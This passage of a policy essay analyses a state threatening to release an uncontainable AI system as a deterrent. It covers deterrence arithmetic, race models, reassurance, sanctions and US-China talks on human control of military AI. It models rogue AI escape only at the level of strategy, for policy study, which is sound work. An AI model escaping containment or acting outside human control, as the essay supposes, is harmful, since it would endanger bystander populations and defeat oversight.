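The comparison undermines the calculation that made the threat attractive to W, which assumed that S would hold back if an attack added about 1 per cent to the chance of a release. If a successful attack would remove a danger that S expected to face for five years, a in the formula (p − a) × H > G is 26 per cent, so S is deterred only if p, the chance of a release after an attack, exceeds 27 per cent. If S expected to face the danger for ten years, p would have to exceed 46 per cent.

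If p is below a, the left side of the formula is negative, and S has a reason to attack even if W has nothing it wants. With p at 10 per cent and a at 26 per cent, destroying the system is worth 16 to S, before subtracting the losses from the war, and conquering W adds just 1. S would then be attacking mainly because of the fear that W hoped would deter it, much as Kahn warned.

W can reduce this danger by improving containment, which lowers a. But it must then persuade S that its engineers can contain the system for years in peacetime and would almost certainly lose control of it in a war. Both claims might be true if W kept the system switched off, with a reliable automatic trigger. They would be hard to prove, though, and S would have some reason to doubt any government that made both.

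### Why a bigger catastrophe may not restrain anyone

Making the system more terrifying might not solve W's problem. That approach fails in David Tan's model of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. Tan, a finance scholar at Macquarie University, considers two states that are each deciding whether to deploy AGI before the other (*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, 2025, revised May 2026).

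The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system turns out to be safe, which happens with probability π. If it is not safe, both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. In the version where the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are

Leader: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower: −(1 − π) × D.

Both lines include the catastrophe, so it cancels when a state compares them. So leading is better than following whenever π × V is greater than I, however large D is.

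Suppose V is 100, I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is 50 per cent. The leader expects to lose 460 and the follower 500, so each state would rather lead. If D rises to 10,000, the expected losses are 4,960 and 5,000, and leading is still better by 40. When D is 1,000, a state that could choose between deploying AGI and nobody ever having it would deploy only for a prize above 1,020, but fear of being second makes it deploy for any prize above 20. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", because states in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. When D is 10,000, the region stretches from 20 to 10,020. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which states act against their own interests, without making either of them wait.

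Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not attack remains safe. D then appears only in the attacker's payoff, so the worse the destruction, the larger the prize needed to justify a first strike.

The result depends on the strong assumption that if one state holds back, the other will go ahead and run the same risk. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both states can choose restraint before a race begins, and cooperation is stable if the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that his model describes a race already under way. Both can be right, in which case the size of the catastrophe matters only while there is still a chance that nobody will deploy. Tan also leaves the value of waiting to later work, although the case for waiting is that safety research raises π.

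W's threat is closer to the nuclear standoff only if its system would stay contained as long as S did not attack. An attack would then create all of the risk, so a larger catastrophe would give S a stronger reason to hold back. If the system might escape anyway, and the chance of a release is 26 per cent whether S strikes or waits, Tan's cancellation applies again. The harm H then has no effect on the comparison, whether it is 100 or 10,000, and S decides on other grounds, such as the cost of the war and the value of W's territory.

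When striking and waiting carry different chances of a release, the size of the harm matters again, but a larger harm can either deter S or give it more reason to strike. Suppose the chance is 26 per cent if S waits. If a strike raises it to 30 per cent, striking adds 4 to S's expected loss when H is 100 and 400 when H is 10,000, so the more harmful system is the better deterrent. If a strike instead lowers it to 20 per cent, striking cuts S's expected loss by 6 when H is 100 and by 600 when H is 10,000, so the more harmful system gives S a hundred times as much reason to strike.

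Tan finds a similar effect, which he calls the saviour premium, when one state thinks it is more careful than the other. If a state believes that its own AGI would be 10 percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's, and D is 1,000, it gains an extra 100 from moving first. A state that fears catastrophe more has more reason to hurry. S's leaders would probably regard W's engineers as careless and their own forces as competent, so they might overestimate the risk of leaving the system alone and underestimate the risk of bombing it.

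W therefore benefits from a more destructive system only if a release after an attack is more likely than an accidental release over the whole period S is considering. Schelling's version of the threat, in which a small chance of disaster was enough, meets this condition only if the accident risk is smaller still. Otherwise, W would have to move towards something like Kahn's automatic machine and accept the risk of false alarms.

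## What rivals can do short of force

Bombing W's system is the response most likely to release it, so S has good reason to try other options first. The most direct is to reduce the fear that led W to make its threat.

### Reassuring W

In the running example, W expects to lose about 3.2 once it has made the threat, mostly through accidents. Without the threat, it would lose 20 if invaded. W therefore does better without the threat if it puts the chance of invasion below about 16 per cent. Its initial estimate was 50 per cent, so S has to lower that estimate a lot, though not to zero.

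In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a similar problem between great powers. They ask how the United States, if it got far ahead in AI, could convince its rivals that it would not use its lead to threaten their survival. Rivals who were not convinced might start a preventive war. Patell and Guest think rivals need only be confident enough in US restraint that such a war looks like a bad choice, and that some may already doubt that AI could give anyone overwhelming power.

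S gives up nothing by promising not to invade, so W learns little from the promise. W would learn more from a costly signal, which a state with bad intentions would hesitate to send. The table applies Patell and Guest's four kinds of costly signal to S and W, with invented examples.

| Signal | When S pays | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge not to invade | S's voters may not punish a leader who breaks a promise to an enemy and profits from it |
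| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A large one-off aid package for W | An S that plans to attack later would pay too |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Yearly funding for neutral observers on the border | An S that plans to attack later would pay too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | A deposit that a neutral country holds | The deposit has to be worth more than S would gain by attacking |

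Sunk and installment costs fail as signals of peaceful intent because an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a peaceful one does. It gets the same quiet period, plus whatever it then conquers. Only tying hands and reducible costs penalize the attack itself.

Patell and Guest doubt that even these would be enough in the case they study, because an unbeatable lead in AI could be worth more than any deposit a government would agree to. A sum that looks enormous today might also look trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. W's problem is easier to solve if it fears an ordinary invasion. S values the conquest at 1, so a deposit worth slightly more than 1 would leave S nothing to gain. But W does not know S's valuation, and if it suspects 10, the deposit has to exceed 10.

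The deposit could be a large number of S's AI chips, housed in a neutral country that could seize or destroy them if S attacked W. S would use the chips remotely and never need them back, which avoids the problem that an aggressor could wait for its money to be returned and then invade. To recover the chips by force, S would have to attack two countries at once. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like it today.

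Even a government that gives a sincere assurance can't guarantee that the next one will honor it. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could give Congress a larger part in decisions to use force, so that a president who ignored it would face political consequences. The wording of such a law matters. One earlier bill covered only combat that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, so a similar law in S would not apply to a plan to overrun W in five days. Regular talks are easier to arrange, and they let each new government in S repeat the assurance and find out whether W believes it.

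The strongest reassurance would make an attack impossible. Patell and Guest consider training AI models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, and building weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and W would also need to know that S had no other models hidden. S has simpler options, such as moving its tanks and landing ships far from W. Satellites would let W check this, and S would need days or weeks to bring them back.

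The hardest part is deciding who acts first. If W destroys its system first, it has only S's promise. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. If S pays its deposit first, W can keep a copy of the system. Exchanging small steps would reduce the problem but not remove it. Reassurance is likely to work only if fear is W's main motive and S still has something valuable at stake after W has disarmed. A government that wanted the system to bully its neighbours would accept the reassurance and keep the system.

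### Leaving W alone and giving way to it

Some of S's politicians will call any reassurance a surrender. Patell and Guest answer the same complaint about American restraint by pointing out that it would benefit the United States itself, since a preventive war against a strong rival would be extremely damaging even if America won. At times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a war. If S doesn't attack W, it gives up a conquest worth 1, or nothing if it never wanted W's territory.

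The threat may be less credible when W uses it to demand something new. Suppose W demands an island that is worth 1 to S, and threatens to release the system if S refuses. W would be risking its own people over an island, so S might put the chance of a release at 0.1 per cent. Refusing then carries an expected loss of 0.1, while handing over the island means a loss of 1. S could therefore have good reason to keep the island, even if the threat gives it a sound reason not to invade W.

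The same arithmetic suggests that S should grant any demand worth less than 0.1, but W could exploit that policy by making many small demands. S would do better to refuse every demand, however small, that W backs with a threat to release the system, and to discuss fishing rights or border crossings only when W makes no such threat. W has little reason to keep making demands that S always refuses.

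Refusal becomes much more dangerous if W has already loosened the containment. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent a week, S's expected loss from each week of holding out is 1, which equals the value of the island. Conceding quickly might then be safer for S, even though it would encourage W and other states to try again. Schwartz and Horowitz, writing about automated nuclear threats, say that the best response depends on how credible the threat is and how much the target values the territory. S could try to avoid the choice by offering to discuss the island once W has restored containment.

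Even leaving W alone might encourage imitators, because other weak states could conclude that the system had protected it. S can weaken that impression by saying that it never meant to invade, which would be hard to disprove. But this will convince few people if S also invades a neighbour that has no such system. S may best discourage imitators by leaving unprotected states alone too.

S might even help W to contain the system. In the running example, S faces a 26 per cent risk of an accidental escape over five years. If better equipment and advice cut that to 5 per cent, S's expected loss would fall by 21. W's threat would also become a better deterrent, because an attack would add more to the risk, but S would give up only a conquest worth 1. As a rough precedent, the United States paid in the 1990s to secure and dismantle former Soviet nuclear weapons, many of which had been aimed at it.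 W would probably not let S's engineers into its data centre, but S could publish its containment methods for everyone or send help through a neutral country. Helping W would be a poor policy if it led other states to build dangerous systems in the hope of getting the same help.

### Making the threat worth less

To stop states from automating nuclear launch, Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that governments declare in advance that they will impose penalties, such as economic sanctions, on any state that intelligence shows to be building such a system. This advice applies fairly well to AI, because W weighs the risks and benefits of its threat, and a penalty would make the threat less attractive.

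The table shows how large the penalty would have to be, using the running example with a 2 per cent accident risk. It assumes that the threat cuts the chance of an attack to 5 per cent in every row.

| Chance of invasion W expects without the threat | Benefit of the threat to W | Penalty that cancels the benefit if W is sure to pay it | Penalty needed if W has an even chance of escaping it |
|---|---|---|---|
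| 50% | 6.8 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| 35% | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 15% | None | None | None |

If a state sees an even chance of being invaded and thinks it might escape sanctions, it would need to expect sanctions about two-thirds as bad as the invasion (a loss of 20) to be deterred. Few governments could impose sanctions that severe. Sanctions are much more promising against a state that is only moderately worried, so they would work best alongside reassurance. If S masses troops on the border while threatening sanctions, W becomes more afraid and the sanctions are less likely to work.

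Neutral countries have good reason to join in. In the earlier example, fifty bystanders together bore an expected loss of about 112 so that W could save 6.8. W is already on bad terms with S, so it may depend more on trade with neutral countries than on trade with S.

Sanctions are riskier once W has the system. They could make an escape more likely by keeping out spare parts and reliable power supplies or by driving W's best engineers abroad. Any sanctions should therefore exempt safety equipment. The governments imposing them should also say exactly what W must do to have them lifted, because otherwise W has no reason to give the system up.

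Schwartz and Horowitz also advise nuclear states to strengthen their ability to retaliate after a first strike, which they call the surest way to avoid being trapped by an automated threat. This advice does not apply to S. S's missiles could not deter an AI system that nobody controls, and W makes its threat because it already expects to lose everything in a war.

The advice makes more sense for W. Schwartz and Horowitz expect automation to tempt states that fear losing their leaders in a sudden attack, and think that stronger retaliatory forces would reduce the temptation. For W, the equivalent of those forces would be deterrence by denial. Its friends could supply mines, air defences and anti-ship missiles, which wouldn't enable W to conquer S. Bystanders would be much safer if W relied on these weapons instead of the AI system, and S might reluctantly agree. The danger would be greatest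 before the weapons arrived, because S would have a reason to attack early.

S can also prepare its networks to withstand an escaped system. RAND's study found no reliable way to stop one that had spread worldwide, but better defences would also help S against accidents and criminals. If those defences cut the harm of a release from 100 to 10, S's expected loss from leaving W's system alone for five years would fall from 26 to 2.6.

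But these defences would also make an invasion less risky for S, so W might see S's drills for disconnecting from the internet as preparation for war, much as the Soviet Union distrusted American missile defences. S could ease W's suspicion by sharing its defensive tools with other countries, including W. The tools would also reduce the harm to W from an accident.

### Agreements on human control

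In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news story on Centrum.cz. Schwartz and Horowitz want a legally binding ban on automated nuclear launch that more nuclear powers would sign and write into their own laws. They concede that verifying compliance would be extremely hard and perhaps impossible, but think a formal public commitment would make the consequences of cheating worse.

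Donald Trump and Xi seem to have widened the understanding when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. (The Trump administration calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence".) According to Centrum.cz, China's own account of the meeting called for keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

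A rule requiring human control would not prohibit most forms of W's threat anyway, because a human makes the decision if W's leader orders the release or an engineer opens the containment. The rule would cover only the automatic trigger.

A joint declaration might fit W's case better. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The same governments would give up little by declaring that no state may threaten to release an AI system it cannot control. The declaration would be useful mainly if each of them also promised not to protect an ally that made such a threat. If W were a friend of China and S a friend of the United States, Beijing might be tempted to shield W from sanctions, although an escaped system could harm China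 too.

### The AI incident channel

The United States and China also agreed in September 2026 to set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI, according to a White House fact sheet described in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they had already held a first round of talks that month alongside trade negotiations.

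On 10 November Bessent said that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next round, but neither government seems to have published an account of it by early December.

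In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects that a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet systems in either country. Both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the governments would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks, and says any incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

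According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the limited results of September's summit might already be close to the most the current relationship allows. There is no sign that the talks have covered deliberate release. Gilad Abiri's commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would help prevent accidents, but they would not restrain a government that wanted the ability to release a dangerous system.

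A similar channel between W and S could keep S from mistaking an accidental escape for a deliberate release. By calling early, W could tell S what had escaped and how to stop it. W would be reluctant to call, since it would be admitting that it had lost its deterrent and harmed its enemy. S could make the call more likely by promising beforehand to treat any escape that W reported promptly as an accident. W might abuse that promise by disguising a deliberate release as an accident, but this would defeat the purpose of the release, since W's threat works only if W openly accepts responsibility.

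### Could anyone verify a ban?

Patell and Guest describe two problems in verifying restraint, and a ban on holding AI for release would face both. Inspectors would have to establish that the known systems were safe and that no others existed. Finding hidden systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a country, and governments that want to keep their AI methods secret would resist close inspection of the known systems.

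W's case is harder still, because its AI model might be legal. A government could keep the same file for research, cyber defence or release, and the only difference might be what its leaders had decided. Inspectors could look for an automatic trigger connected to the containment, or for written orders to open it in a war, but they would be unlikely to find a copy in a safe. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which Western governments came to understand largely through defectors. A ban on holding AI for release would also depend on insiders, so governments should protect engineers who report violations.

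However, W can't use a secret system to deter anyone. Its government has to tell S about the system, which means admitting that it broke the ban. A ban on making the threat would be much easier to enforce than a ban on having the system, because a breach would usually be public. W could give vague hints instead, but those frighten people less. It could also withdraw from the agreement in a crisis, as North Korea announced it was doing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but that would warn everyone that a threat might follow.

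The current US government might not support a binding treaty. According to VOA, Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Several countries could announce joint sanctions without a treaty, and the sanctions would apply even to a state that had signed nothing.

### When S cannot tell a bluff from a real system

If S does not want to invade W and W has kept its containment closed, S should leave W alone and refuse its demands, whether or not W is bluffing. Knowing whether W is bluffing becomes urgent if S has its own reasons for war or W starts to loosen the containment.

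Schwartz and Horowitz want NATO countries to practice responding to automated nuclear threats in war games and to prepare a playbook for them. The advice applies almost unchanged to AI threats, and S can follow it before anyone makes one. Without preparation, S might have only hours to decide who could judge W's claim, which networks to disconnect and whom to call in W.

S could start with precautions that make sense whether or not W is bluffing. It could postpone military exercises near W's border, warn W before moving aircraft, and leave W's power supply and communications alone, since an outage could set off a sensor or lead a nervous officer to think an invasion had begun. It could also keep in touch with W's leaders and with the people who run the containment. Suppose a precaution means a loss of 0.05 for S, a release would mean a loss of 100, and S thinks there is a 20 per cent chance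 that the system is real. The precaution is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a release from a real system by more than a quarter of a percentage point. A bluffer would get the same treatment without deserving it, but S would lose very little.

If S thinks the system is 20 per cent likely to be real, and that attacking a real system would have a 5 per cent chance of releasing it, then attacking and staying at home are about equally good. If S knew the truth, it would attack only if W was bluffing. This would be worth much more, an average of 0.8 out of a possible 1, so S has a strong incentive to delay an attack and investigate.

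W can see this too. If inspectors find nothing, S will invade, so a bluffing W will admit them only if S has already given a guarantee that holds whatever they find. One way to arrange this would be for a neutral country to seal W's data centre and report only that it had done so. A bluffing W would not have to admit that it had nothing, and a W with a real system would have closed it down without giving S the details. S would not learn whether W had been bluffing, and W might have a copy elsewhere, but the most dangerous site would be secure.

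S also has to make it possible for W's leader to retreat. An ultimatum with a deadline might leave him to choose between public humiliation and a release, when he may not be thinking clearly. A public promise not to invade would let him say that the threat had worked and was no longer needed. John F. Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by publicly promising that the United States would not invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles, which let Nikita Khrushchev claim to have protected an ally. Kennedy also agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, but insisted on keeping that secret because he did not want other governments to think that threatening the United States had worked.
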